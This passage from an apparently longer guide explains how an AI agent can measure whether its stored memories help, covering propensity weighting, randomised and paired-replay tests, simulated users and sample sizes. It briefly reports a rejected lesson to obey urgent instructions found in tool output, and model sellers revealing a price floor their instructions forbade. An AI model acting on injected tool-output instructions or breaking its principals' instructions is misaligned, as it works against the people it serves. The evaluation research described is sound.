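The agent may have good reasons to use a lesson more often in some cases than in others. It can keep doing so if it sometimes makes the opposite choice and records the propensity, which is the probability that it uses a given lesson in a given case. If the furniture seller sets the propensity at 0.8 when the market looks strong and 0.2 when it looks weak, it will get the same misleading totals as before, 64% with the lesson and 46% without.

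Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for differences in how likely each case was to get the lesson. It weights each case by one divided by the probability of what the agent actually did, so a case that had a 20% chance of getting the lesson, and got it, counts as five cases.

| | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong market, with the lesson | 56 of 80 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 70 | 100 |
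| Weak market, with the lesson | 8 of 20 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 40 | 100 |
| Strong market, without it | 14 of 20 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 70 | 100 |
| Weak market, without it | 32 of 80 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 40 | 100 |

The weighted success rate is 110/200 = 55% with the lesson and 55% without it. The estimated effect is Σ(ZY/e)/Σ(Z/e) − Σ((1−Z)Y/(1−e))/Σ((1−Z)/(1−e)), where Z is 1 if the agent used the lesson and 0 otherwise, e is the propensity, and Y is the outcome.

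The formula uses the propensity but not the state of the market, so errors in the market record do no harm here, although they spoiled the earlier comparison within each state. The agent knows the propensity exactly because it set that propensity from the record it had, even if the record was wrong.

Uneven odds reduce precision. The 100 weighted cases with the lesson give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones, and if a lesson were used with a propensity of 0.01, each case that used it would count a hundred times. At a propensity of exactly 0 or 1, one side of the comparison has no cases to weight. Statisticians use the term "positivity" for the requirement that both sides be possible for each case. A retrieval step that always returns the five best matches violates it every time.

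### Memories that never reach the agent

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, work out what this does to estimates of a memory's value. For a given question, they write the utility of a memory m as

U(m) = P(the system retrieves m) × U_R(m),

where U_R(m) is the change in the expected result when m is in the model's input instead of another memory. If the system never retrieves m, the first factor is zero, so U(m) is zero however useful m would have been. An engineer who tests m by deleting it from the store will see no change at all, just as with a worthless memory.

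Their method changes retrieval instead of the store. In the main experiment, the model's input had room for six memories:

1. The researchers chose a pool of about 32 memories to test.
2. For each run, ordinary retrieval filled four of the six places.
3. A random schedule, drawn up in advance, filled the other two from the pool.
4. For each memory, they compared the average score of the runs that the schedule gave it with the average of the other runs.

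With 90 runs there are 180 reserved places, so each of the 32 memories gets five or six. Behnam and Wang call this balanced assignment. If they had drawn each memory independently, about a third would have appeared fewer than five times. Balance also simplifies the arithmetic, because a memory's propensity is the same in every run (5/90 or 6/90) and the weights cancel.

One question asked which streaming service a user had started using most recently. The answer was Disney+, and finding it required a remark about a documentary the user had seen there during a free trial. That remark ranked 23rd of 458 memories for relevance. When the researchers removed memories from the store at random, the remark never reached the model in 90 runs. Its estimated value was therefore zero, with a standard error of zero, even though the runs provided no information about its value. When the researchers forced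 the remark to appear six times, they got a noisy estimate of +0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.33.

Such memories were common. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, ordinary retrieval never found 54% of the 113 memories that the questions required. On LoCoMo, which uses multi-session conversations, it never found 67% of 359. Retrieving more memories is an inefficient solution. In Mem0, a memory system in commercial use, recovering half of the missed memories would have meant retrieving 138 out of an average of 291.

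The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a required memory gets a higher estimate than one that isn't required, so guessing scores 0.5. Random removal from the store scored 0.54 and the reserved places scored 0.66. The two methods did equally well on memories that ordinary retrieval almost always found, so the improvement came from the memories that only the reserved places could test.

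Giving up two places lowered the average answer score from 0.223 to 0.197, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from two of the 30 questions, both of which ordinary retrieval had answered well.

The opposite problem remains when retrieval always picks a memory, because there are no runs without it to compare. Behnam and Wang tried a version that sometimes forced such memories out, and discrimination hardly rose (0.67). Forcing memories out may help more when an agent has few lessons. If the careers agent gives "ask for a different role" to every client who is unhappy at work, it will never see how such clients do without that advice.

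### From one question to the next

An agent needs to know how much a memory will help in future cases, and the estimates predicted this poorly. On LoCoMo, estimates made separately for each question scored 0.78 for discrimination on that same question. The researchers then tried to predict how much each memory would contribute to new questions about the same conversation. They tried the average estimate, the highest estimate, and the estimate from the most similar earlier question, but no correlation was much above 0.1. The benchmark's own labels of which memories each new question needed had a correlation of 0.29, so the contributions were at least partly predictable.

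Most of the required memories mattered for only one question in about thirty, so averaging in the zeros from the other questions made their value look small. Taking the highest estimate instead made nearly every memory look worth keeping. Behnam and Wang therefore don't propose using their estimates to decide which memories to delete.

These were question-answering tasks with known answers and immediate scores. The researchers could put the same question to the model 90 times with different memories, and more than 80,000 model calls cost them $193. The bracket negotiator gets each contract only once, so it has to average over different cases, and averages of that kind failed to carry over. They may be more informative for a lesson, which is meant to apply to many cases, than for a remark about a free trial, but the experiment contained no lessons.

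The researchers also knew which memories the questions required when they built their pool, and the practical selection rules they tested missed nearly all of those memories. A negotiator with a dozen lessons could avoid such misses by testing every lesson, but each would then get fewer trials.

### The effect of showing and the effect of using

A random draw controls which lessons the model sees, but not what it does with them. In the 8,000 software-repair runs that Xu and colleagues examined, the agent acted on only 714 memory entries. The judge rated 421 of these as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as making no difference, and couldn't classify the other 213.

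Success rates with memory stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the rate without it, even though there were 421 helpful uses and only 16 harmful ones. Helpful uses occurred in at most about 7% of runs for any system, and 68% of those runs were on tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory.

Choosing at random which cases include a lesson lets the agent estimate two effects. The effect of showing the lesson is the difference in average outcomes between all the cases drawn to include it and all the cases drawn to exclude it, whether or not anyone acted on it. The agent can then estimate the effect of taking the recommended action by dividing that difference by the change that showing the lesson produced in how often people took the action. Comparing clients who followed the advice with clients who didn't does not measure this second effect, as the AI Security Institute's trial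 showed.

Suppose showing the careers agent its lesson raises the share of clients who make a proper request for a different role from 10% to 34%, and the success rate by 4.8 points. Among the clients whose behaviour changed, the request raised the success rate by 4.8/0.24 = 20 points.

This division assumes that the lesson works only by changing whether clients make the request. Zhao and colleagues found that meaningless symbols helped an agent almost as much as real lessons did, so the assumption can fail. It is safer to compare the lesson with an irrelevant note of the same length, as drug trials compare a drug with a placebo.

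The agent should use the effect of showing a lesson to decide whether to keep retrieving it in its current form. If showing the lesson has a small effect but using it has a large one, the advice is good, and the agent should reword the lesson or retrieve it at a better moment.

### What to randomise when outcomes are slow

The careers agent should draw once per client. If it drew again at every conversation, most clients would soon have heard the advice, and they would still know it when a later draw withheld the lesson. The negotiator can draw once per contract, unless what it does in one contract affects the next one with the same supplier. Then it should draw once per supplier. Clients who work for the same manager should share one draw, because one client's request may affect how the manager treats the others.

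Randomising more often is useful when effects appear quickly. In a micro-randomised trial, a phone program repeatedly decides at random whether to send a person a prompt. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, studied 373 adults in a 60-day text-message programme. Each day, the program chose with equal probability among six kinds of advice and no advice, and three hours later it asked for a mood rating from 1 to 9. No kind of advice raised the average rating by more than 0.06 points, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

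Average mood nevertheless rose during the first two weeks, so an agent that compared early ratings with later ones would have credited its advice. Two kinds of message did seem to help people in poor or fair health who received them in the morning. But the researchers checked six kinds of message against several characteristics, so that result needs to be tested in another trial.

When outcomes take months to arrive, an agent should make fewer random draws of which lessons to use. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing a trial design, recommends micro-randomised trials for measuring effects that appear within hours. For measuring the effects of weeks or months of treatment, it recommends a design that randomises each person at only a few points.

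*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) shows how to estimate late effects from frequent draws anyway. For each decision point, the method compares the final outcomes of people who got a prompt then with those of people who didn't, weighted by propensity, and leaves the other draws as they were. Qian applied it to HeartSteps, in which 37 people could receive a suggestion to walk or stretch at 210 moments over six weeks. The program sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 if the person was eligible. The final outcome was the average number of steps per day in week 6.

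Sending one suggestion during the first five weeks raised that number by an estimated 69 steps, with a 95% interval from −107 to 245. The estimate for the very first suggestion was 344 steps (−74 to 761), and later suggestions seemed to do less. Qian takes this as a sign that early prompts matter more, but the interval for the decline also includes zero. The trial made thousands of random draws but had final outcomes for only 37 people. The negotiator would have the same difficulty if it randomised every message in a two-year contract, because it could learn which wording wins a quick concession but little more about deliveries two years later.

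### Lessons that depend on each other

When an agent chooses at random whether to use a lesson, it can measure the lesson's average effect across whatever else it is doing. Suppose offering a two-year term gains the client 4% when the agent also asks for a cap on price rises, and loses 2% when it doesn't. If the agent asks for a cap in half of its contracts, the average effect of the two-year term will be 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1%. If it asks for a cap in 90% of them, the average will be a gain of 3.4%, and if it asks in 10%, a loss of 1.4%. All three averages are correct, but each applies only to an agent that asks for a cap that often.

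Behnam and Wang found an extreme case of this. One question asked for the total number of hours a user had spent gaming, and the hours were spread over several memories. One of these, which recorded 10 hours, had an estimated value of −0.26, even though the right answer depended on it. When the model saw this memory without the others, it reported part of the total as the whole.

If the negotiator suspects that two lessons interact, it should randomize each one separately and compare all four combinations. For lessons that probably don't interact, separate randomization needs few contracts, because each contract helps to test every lesson. If the negotiator flips a separate coin for each of five lessons before every contract, 40 contracts will include about 20 with each lesson and 20 without it. It doesn't need to try all 32 subsets to learn each lesson's average effect.

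One lesson can also prevent the agent from using another. If "Threaten to walk away" often ends the negotiation, the agent gets fewer chances to use its lesson about delivery dates. Qian's method counts this loss as part of the effect of the earlier decision. The agent can do the same if it judges each lesson on the final result of every case in its draw, including those that ended early.

### Waiting for the results

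The negotiator should add the propensity and the result of the draw to the record it makes before acting. A program should make the draw, because a model making the choice itself could let the case influence it. If the negotiator later departs from the draw, the case still belongs to the group it was drawn into. Moving it would bring back the confounding that the draw removed.

Choosing lessons at random also makes delay easier to handle. The cases with and without a lesson are about the same ages, so the agent can compare their success rates so far without correcting for age, unless the lesson changes how quickly successes arrive. Clients who never answer follow-ups are still a problem, because a lesson may affect who replies. The agent can change the odds of using a lesson as early signs come in, as long as it keeps each case's original propensity to weight its outcome.

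### Testing a lesson on one client

Some clients return often enough for the agent to run a trial with a single person. Doctors do this with treatments whose effects appear soon and then wear off. Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, recruited 200 people who had stopped or were thinking of stopping statins, which lower cholesterol, because of muscle symptoms. Each person was assigned six two-month periods, three with a statin and three with a placebo, in random order and without knowing which was which. The researchers measured symptoms only in the last week of each period, so that any effects of the previous period had time to fade.

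On a scale from 0 to 10, symptoms averaged 0.11 points lower with the statin than with the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. The participants had blamed the drug for symptoms that were just as bad without it. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022), in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, give two possible reasons. People may attribute everyday aches to the drug, or taking any tablet may bring on real symptoms. Clients could misjudge the effects of advice in similar ways.

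These trials are demanding, and 43% of the participants didn't finish. Those who finished could see their own results, and 99 of the 113 who received them found the trial helpful. For 17 people, symptoms averaged at least one point higher with the statin, so the overall result wasn't conclusive for everyone.

The negotiator could run such a trial with a supplier that takes an order every month. In a random half of 12 orders, it would ask about delivery dates before discussing price. It couldn't test the two-year term this way, because each use lasts two years. The careers agent couldn't test advice to resign either, because a client can't undo a resignation. Even with monthly orders, the supplier may come to expect the question about delivery, and that expectation may not wear off as a drug's effect does.

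### Withholding a lesson that seems good

A client pays for the agent's best work. If the agent believes a lesson helps, leaving it out at random seems to sacrifice that client's interests for the benefit of later clients.

Medical researchers have argued over the same objection for decades. Their usual answer is equipoise, which *Evidence-based uncertainty* defines as genuine, rational uncertainty about which treatment is better. While that uncertainty lasts, a doctor who randomises isn't knowingly giving anyone the worse option. Charles Fried's original version required the individual investigator to be undecided. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* explains that Benjamin Freedman later argued that uncertainty among doctors in general is enough, even if the individual doctor has a preference. Four surgeons interviewed for *Facilitating trial recruitment* worked on that basis,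 and were willing to randomise their patients even though they preferred one of the two operations under test.

Freedman's version suits an agent better. A model that has just written a lesson may express great confidence in it after one case, so that confidence shouldn't determine whether the lesson can be withheld at random. A more useful test is whether competent human negotiators or careers advisers would disagree about the lesson. They probably would disagree about whether to offer a two-year term, but they would all agree that a client should be told if the deadline for a legal claim is next week, so the agent should never withhold that.

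The objection is even weaker for a pending lesson. The cautious plan uses the two-year term in only five of fifty contracts, so the other 45 go without it however the agent chooses the five. Choosing them at random, say one from each group of ten, makes the comparison fair.

The agent shouldn't choose at random when something about a client clearly favours one option. If a client says that their manager dismissed the last person who asked for a different role, the agent should give the advice that fits and leave that client out of the trial. HeartSteps likewise never sent suggestions to people who were driving. These exclusions don't bias the comparison as long as the agent makes them before the random draw, but the result then applies only to the kinds of client who stayed in.

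An agent can also shift the odds towards whichever option is doing better, so that fewer clients get the worse one. Critics say this abandons equipoise, because the trial now favours one option. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* responds that these critics treat the odds as one party's beliefs and assume that uncertainty requires even odds. The dispute makes little practical difference to the bracket negotiator, because that agent has no final outcomes to act on for the first two years.

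Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a trial. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* cites Nicolas Fillion's further condition that the trial must be able to reduce the uncertainty. An agent that sees four such clients a year can't meet that condition, so it would withhold the lesson from some of them without learning whether it helps.

Clients may dislike having lessons varied at random even when it does them no harm. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) defend the finding that people rate an experiment less favourably than the options it compares. Their critics had reproduced the original result but found that it didn't generalise to altered scenarios.

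Online platforms usually test versions of their messages without asking anyone. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes the risk as usually minimal, but recommends consent, or an explanation afterwards, for sensitive topics. Advice about someone's job is sensitive enough to call for consent. When the careers agent asks for permission to follow up, it can also explain that it sometimes varies its advice where nobody knows which approach is better, and ask whether the client agrees to this. A client who declines should get the advice the agent currently thinks is best.

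## Replaying a case with and without the lesson

An agent doesn't have to withhold a lesson from a real client if it can test the lesson on a copy of the case. In a paired replay, a program saves the state of a case and runs the agent with the lesson. It then restores the saved state and runs the agent again without the lesson, keeping the model, the tools and the other lessons the same. The difference between the two results estimates the lesson's effect on that case, Y₁ − Y₀, which nobody can observe in a real negotiation.

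### What pairing removes and what it leaves

Replaying each case with and without the lesson keeps differences between cases from affecting the comparison. Suppose suppliers' average discounts vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, while discounts from repeated negotiations with the same supplier vary with a standard deviation of 2. If the agent uses a lesson with n suppliers and leaves it out with n others, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2(5² + 2²)/n = 58/n. If it replays both versions with the same n suppliers, each supplier's average discount cancels out, and the variance is 2 × 2²/n = 8/n. This is about one-seventh of the variance for the same number of runs, provided the lesson helps equally with every supplier.

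The remaining variation comes from the runs themselves, because a language model doesn't write the same messages every time. Suppose a lesson raises the chance of success in a case from 70% to 80%. If the agent runs the case once with the lesson and once without it, only the run with the lesson will succeed 24% of the time, only the run without it will succeed 14% of the time, and otherwise both will have the same result. To measure the effect in this case with a standard error of 5 points, the agent would need about 150 runs of each version. To estimate the average effect over many cases, it should spread those runs over different cases, because repeating one case reveals nothing about the others. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) compares agents with and without written skills on the same task, model and surrounding software, and repeats each condition three times. But it has only four tasks, so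 it can't show much about how skills perform on others.

Replays can also show whether the content of a memory matters. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) studies agents that keep notes in files during long tasks. It splits each run into three copies when the agent first loses its earlier context and has to rely on its notes. One copy kept the notes, another got blank ones, and the third got notes of similar length from a different task. Blank notes lowered success by 14.1 percentage points on average, and the wrong notes lowered it by 11.5. The content clearly mattered here, unlike in the tests where Zhao and colleagues replaced condensed lessons with meaningless symbols. However, these were notes on the current task, not lessons from earlier cases.

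*Is this machine playing?* (2026) tests knowledge that agents had written down while exploring a simulated world. One goal was to build many towers, but the world contained only enough blocks for two. Agents could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough to shatter it. After every mention of this technique was erased from one agent's memory, its average over five runs fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals didn't change. Erasing every mention was important because an agent may have copied a lesson into its later notes.

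Paired runs also reveal lessons that are harmless but unnecessary. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes a system that learns when to load a written skill. When it learned only from runs with the skill, it succeeded just as often as when it learned from paired runs, but it loaded the skill for almost every task. Most of the tasks were solvable without the skill, but the skill still got credit when they succeeded.

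### Testing a lesson where it shouldn't apply

A lesson can pass a replay of the case it came from and still do damage elsewhere. *When Should Agents Remember?* therefore compares the agent with and without each new lesson on four groups of cases. For the lesson about offering a two-year term, they might be:

- the source case, meaning the original negotiation and slight variations of it
- similar cases, such as negotiations with other suppliers of standard parts
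- look-alike cases where the lesson shouldn't apply, such as a client who also wants a low price but plans to drop the product next year
- solved cases, meaning earlier negotiations that already went well without the lesson

After a preliminary study with these groups, the researchers built a gate that every lesson must pass before the agent stores it. To pass, a lesson must raise the average score on 8 similar cases by at least 3 points, fail in no more than 5% of 16 cases chosen to make it fail, and lower the average score on 16 solved cases by no more than 1 point.

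In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on similar cases. These 101 lessons failed in 22.8% of the cases designed to break them, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons. If the agent had tested its lessons only on similar cases, it would have stored about as many unsafe lessons as safe ones.

Some of these lessons need only a narrower scope. One was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised the score on similar cases by 10.4 points but failed in 3 of the 16 difficult cases, for example when the user wanted a second event. The system then limited the lesson to requests to change the time of an event when exactly one event matched. The gain fell to 7.6 points, and the failures disappeared. Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions that appeared in a tool's output. It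 failed in 5 of 16 cases, and the system rejected it because no simple condition separated the good uses from the bad ones.

Sixteen cases are enough to catch many bad lessons but too few to show that a lesson is safe. One failure in sixteen is a rate of 6.25%, so a lesson can pass the gate only if it never fails. But a lesson that fails in 17% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing all sixteen. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, the agent would need 59 cases without a failure. It should also use new cases after narrowing a lesson, since it chose the new condition to fit the old ones.

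The gate also depends on a verifier. With a verifier, 3.6% of the stored lessons later proved harmful. When the researchers replaced it with a language model's judgment, the share rose to 9.4%, almost as high as the 10.6% they got by leaving out the difficult cases. The careers agent would have no verifier and would have to rely on the model's judgment.

### Promoting and retiring lessons by replay

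StepLearn promotes a lesson when its predictions come true, whereas DiscernMem promotes one when replays show that it helps. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe DiscernMem in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, a multi-agent paper unrelated to the mental-health study with the same main title. DiscernMem works with teams of agents in which each lesson belongs to one role, such as a critic. After a task, it replays the whole team's work twice, once with a single lesson and once without any lessons. The difference in score is the lesson's effect on that task, and a difference of 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as neutral.

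| Change of status | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Provisional to active | Effects from at least two tasks, with a positive average and none negative |
| Provisional to inactive | Effects from at least three tasks, with a negative average, at least two negative and none positive |
| Provisional to inactive | The lesson changed the run in at least five tasks, but every effect was neutral |
| Active to inactive | The three latest effects were all negative |
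| Any status to inactive | The system found a fault in a lesson it had used and couldn't repair it |
| Inactive to provisional | The agent proposes the same lesson again, and a new replay shows a positive effect |

The task that produced the lesson doesn't count. Agents can use both provisional and active lessons, but not inactive ones.

DiscernMem checks whether the agent used a lesson in the wrong situation before counting harm against it. One lesson told the critic to keep only the main director when a film listed several. The agent later retrieved it for a question about a film's composer, and the critic rejected the correct answer because the person wasn't the director. The system left the lesson unchanged, and it helped again on later questions about directors.

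DiscernMem had the highest average score in each of three multi-agent frameworks, beating the best earlier method by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Its reported gains over agents without memory were 11 to 17 points, but the scores for those agents came from an earlier paper. Hao and colleagues also ran their own system without lessons. In one framework, it scored 26.4 on planning and 80.8 on coding, while the earlier paper's agents scored 16.4 and 68.4. Giving the same system lessons added 2.7 points on planning and less than one on coding. Each score comes from a single run, so even these gains are uncertain.

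The promotion rule would work poorly on negotiations whose outcomes vary from run to run. Suppose 70% of simulated negotiations succeed without a lesson, and the agent runs each case once with the lesson and once without. After two cases, a useless lesson has a 29% chance of being promoted, and a lesson that raises the success rate to 80% has a 36% chance. The agent would have to run each version many times before recording an effect as positive or negative.

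Testing each lesson alone also causes problems when lessons depend on each other. In the earlier example, offering a two-year term helps the client only if the agent also asks for a cap on price rises. DiscernMem would test the two-year term without the cap and retire a useful lesson. The agent could instead remove one lesson at a time from the full set, but if two lessons give the same advice, removing either one changes nothing, and both will look useless. Replays should therefore use the combinations of lessons that the agent retrieves.

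### Checking another action from the same moment

A replay can also help an agent write a better lesson in the first place. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *CounterMem*, describe a system that looks for corrections to failed actions:

1. After a failure, it proposes up to four small changes to the action.
2. It tries each one from a copy of the state in which the action failed.
3. If a change raises the score by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, it stores the original action, the corrected one, both results and the conditions for using the correction.
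4. In a later task, it offers the agent at most one stored correction, or none.

For example, an agent asked to find people aged at least 18 might write a database query that returns only people over 18. The system tests a query that includes 18-year-olds, confirms that the result improves, and stores the correction for requests that include the boundary value.

CounterMem improved two kinds of agent on all 12 benchmarks, by an average of 12.6 points. In four of the six subject areas, it raised one agent's average score by 18.5 points. Storing suggestions without checking them raised that score by only 5.2 points, and checking alternatives without storing them for later tasks raised it by 7.1.

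Even a checked correction can be wrong for the next task. Pu and colleagues tested the system on look-alike requests, such as one for people strictly over 18. Using memory made the outcome worse in 11.8% of these requests. That share rose to 34.2% when the researchers removed the stored conditions.

CounterMem compares each new attempt with the recorded failure, which is fair if the same query always gives the same result. In negotiation, it would credit changes for successes that were due to luck. Suppose 70% of negotiations succeed whatever the agent writes. If the agent retries a failed negotiation four times, each with a different pointless change to its message, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99%, and the agent would then store a useless change as a correction. To avoid this, the agent should also rerun the original message several times.

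### Why replay needs simulated people

All these systems rely on tasks that they can restart and score automatically. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that tasks judged by people and tasks with irreversible actions don't provide this evidence directly. The bracket negotiator can restore its own files to how they were on the morning of a negotiation, but the supplier will still remember the offer.

The agent can still replay its own part by stopping a stored transcript before one of its messages and writing that message several times with the lesson and several times without it. If the two sets are much the same, the lesson probably had little effect at that point. If they differ, the transcript can't show how the supplier would have answered a message the agent never sent, so the agent needs a simulated supplier to estimate the reply.

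TradeWar did not have this problem because all its countries were simulated. For a real client, the value of a replay depends on how closely the simulated client behaves like the real one.

### Simulated negotiators compared with people

Many simulated negotiators end almost every negotiation the same way. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns, with an authority deciding anything they left unresolved. The study used four families of language model and three scenarios. Without a structured notebook, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement, and turning on the models' reasoning modes made no difference.

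The conversations could look realistic even when the outcomes didn't vary. In one scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened its position in 93% of negotiations and never followed the same path twice, but all 15 negotiations failed. It would have seemed like a good simulator to anyone who checked only the variety of its messages.

Agreement was possible under the same rules. When the models kept notes on concessions and open issues, they reached agreement in 141 of 180 negotiations. Simple scripted negotiators that conceded as time ran out agreed in 14 of 15. Andric didn't run the same negotiations with people, so the study can't show what the right rate would be. It instead compares the results with real negotiated rulemaking, where about a third of proceedings reach full consensus. The models without notes almost always failed to agree, while some of those with notes almost always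 agreed. Andric considers both patterns implausible.

A simulator like this can hide the effect of a lesson. Suppose a lesson raises the rate of agreement with real suppliers from 50% to 65%. If simulated suppliers never agree, a paired replay will show 0% agreement both with and without the lesson. If they always agree, as the models in Liang and Xu's experiments nearly did, it will show 100% both times. More runs would make the wrong answer look more certain. Before testing a lesson, the agent should therefore check that its simulated counterparts agree and refuse at rates similar to those in its real cases.

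Simulated bargaining may produce realistic totals even when the behaviour is unrealistic. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs based on Bayesian statistics in the same trading game. People and language models achieved similar total gains, but the models made cautious offers and accepted most offers they received, while people made strategic concessions guided by fairness.

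Differences between how language models and people negotiate could bias a replay in favour of a particular lesson. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people opened near the middle of the range that both sides could accept, and settled at its midpoint of $230,000. Buyers played by language models all opened at $225,000, the seller's minimum. Several model sellers revealed their minimum early, although their instructions forbade it. Against such sellers, the lesson "Ask for the other side's lowest price" would look excellent, but most real sellers wouldn't answer truthfully. These were mostly small models from 2025, so newer ones may be less likely to reveal their minimum.

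### Simulated clients compared with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start, behaved more alike and objected less when something went wrong. They also often rated the agent more favourably than people did. A simulated careers client might mention the difficult manager in the first message, which a real client might never do.

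*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which is as large as the effect of many useful lessons. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a lesson tested in simulation may be less reliable for clients who speak those dialects.

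Training simulated users on real conversations may help. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulated users trained this way and reports that assistants performed substantially worse with them than with the usual cooperative ones.

Pairing removes some of these errors. If a simulated client rates every conversation 10 points too high, the difference between the ratings with and without the lesson is still correct. But if the simulated client overrates the behaviour that the lesson produces, only the rating with the lesson is too high, and the difference is wrong. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested whether existing checks would detect a simulated user that favoured one agent. None of the three sets of checks detected it, although the favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks. The lesson "Begin by telling the client that the plan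 is sound" could benefit from the same kind of error.

### What passing or failing a simulation is worth

When a simulation is easy, a lesson's failure can be stronger evidence than its success. Suppose 95% of useful lessons and 70% of useless ones pass a test with a cooperative simulated supplier, and half of all candidates are useful. A pass raises the probability that a lesson is useful from 50% to only 58%, whereas a failure lowers it to 14%. If a lesson about delivery dates fails with a simulated supplier that agrees to almost everything, the agent has little reason to try it on a real one.

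This reasoning requires a simulator in which success is easier than in reality. The lesson "Stop pressing before the supplier walks away" would show no benefit with a simulated supplier who never walks away, but it could be valuable in practice. The agent should reject a lesson only if the simulated person can behave in the way the lesson is meant to handle.

Simulation also helps find lessons that are too broad, because the agent can often see the mistake in its own message. Suppose a simulated client mentions that their manager dismissed the last person who asked for a different role. If the agent still recommends asking, the lesson needs a condition, even if the client's reply is unrealistic.

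But the agent has to invent the right situations. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for deciding whether to store a fact about a user. The method generates three possible future requests: one where the fact should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where it might mislead. A model then compares replies with and without the fact. The method matched users' decisions in 75.2% of 1,079 cases, but storing everything would have matched 72.2%. Users rejected 31 facts because the assistant might apply them in the wrong context, and the method rejected only 4 of those. A newer model raised the overall match to 77.9%. The conversations behind these cases were synthetic.

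A few real cases can correct a simulation. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a research design that uses prediction-powered inference to combine observations of people with a model's predictions. Suppose the careers agent simulates 1,000 clients with a lesson, and 90% succeed. It also has real outcomes for a random sample of 50 of those clients. The simulation predicted success for 88% of the 50, but only 70% succeeded, so the agent lowers its estimate by 18 points to 72%. If the same procedure without the lesson lowers the estimate from 82% to 67%, the lesson's estimated effect is 5 points instead of the simulated 8.

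With 50 real outcomes in each group, the margin of error would still be far wider than 5 points unless the simulation accurately predicted which clients would succeed. The agent also has to use the lesson in real cases and wait for their outcomes.

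## Why some lessons are never confirmed, and what to do with them

A few real outcomes can correct a simulation, but they are rarely enough to show whether a lesson works. For many lessons, the agent will never have enough outcomes to tell, and for some, more cases of the same kind wouldn't help.

### Too few cases

Suppose half of the careers agent's clients succeed without a lesson and 55% succeed with it, and the agent decides at random who gets it. The agent wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none. In each arm (with the lesson and without it) it needs about

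n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5% risk and the 80% power. Here n is 7.85 × 0.4975/0.0025, or about 1,560.

| Rise in success | Cases in each arm | Time at ten cases a week | Time at one case every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 6 years | 120 years |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 18 months | 30 years |
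| 50% to 70% | 90 | 4 months | 7 years |

The last column applies to the bracket negotiator, which would then have to wait two more years for the final contracts to end. If only 40% of the careers agent's clients answer its follow-ups, its times become two and a half times as long, and the missing answers may still bias the result.

Measuring an amount can take fewer cases than measuring a yes-or-no result. In the earlier supplier example, the discounts had a total standard deviation of about 5.4 points, so the negotiator could detect an extra 3 points of discount with about 51 contracts in each arm, or four years' work.

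### Luck and task order

Even when hundreds of tasks are scored promptly and correctly, it can be hard to confirm that a memory store helps. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested ReasoningBank and a similar system, Agent Workflow Memory, on three benchmarks of web tasks. They ran each experiment three times and told the lesson writer the true result of every task. On WebArena's 812 tasks, ReasoningBank raised average success by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Adding memory also made results vary more across repeated runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

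WebArena's usual order starts with easier tasks. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 points worse with memory than without it. In some runs a map website failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with a formula for points on a sphere. The estimates were occasionally right, so the agent stored the method, and the earlier a run stored it, the more often the agent used it later. Giving the lesson writer more detailed feedback and clearer instructions recovered only 31% of the loss from shuffling.

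A working agent goes through its cases only once, in the order they arrive. If the negotiator's results improve over five years, that is a single observation about its whole memory store. Random draws within those years can still test individual lessons.

### When nothing happens, or it happens once

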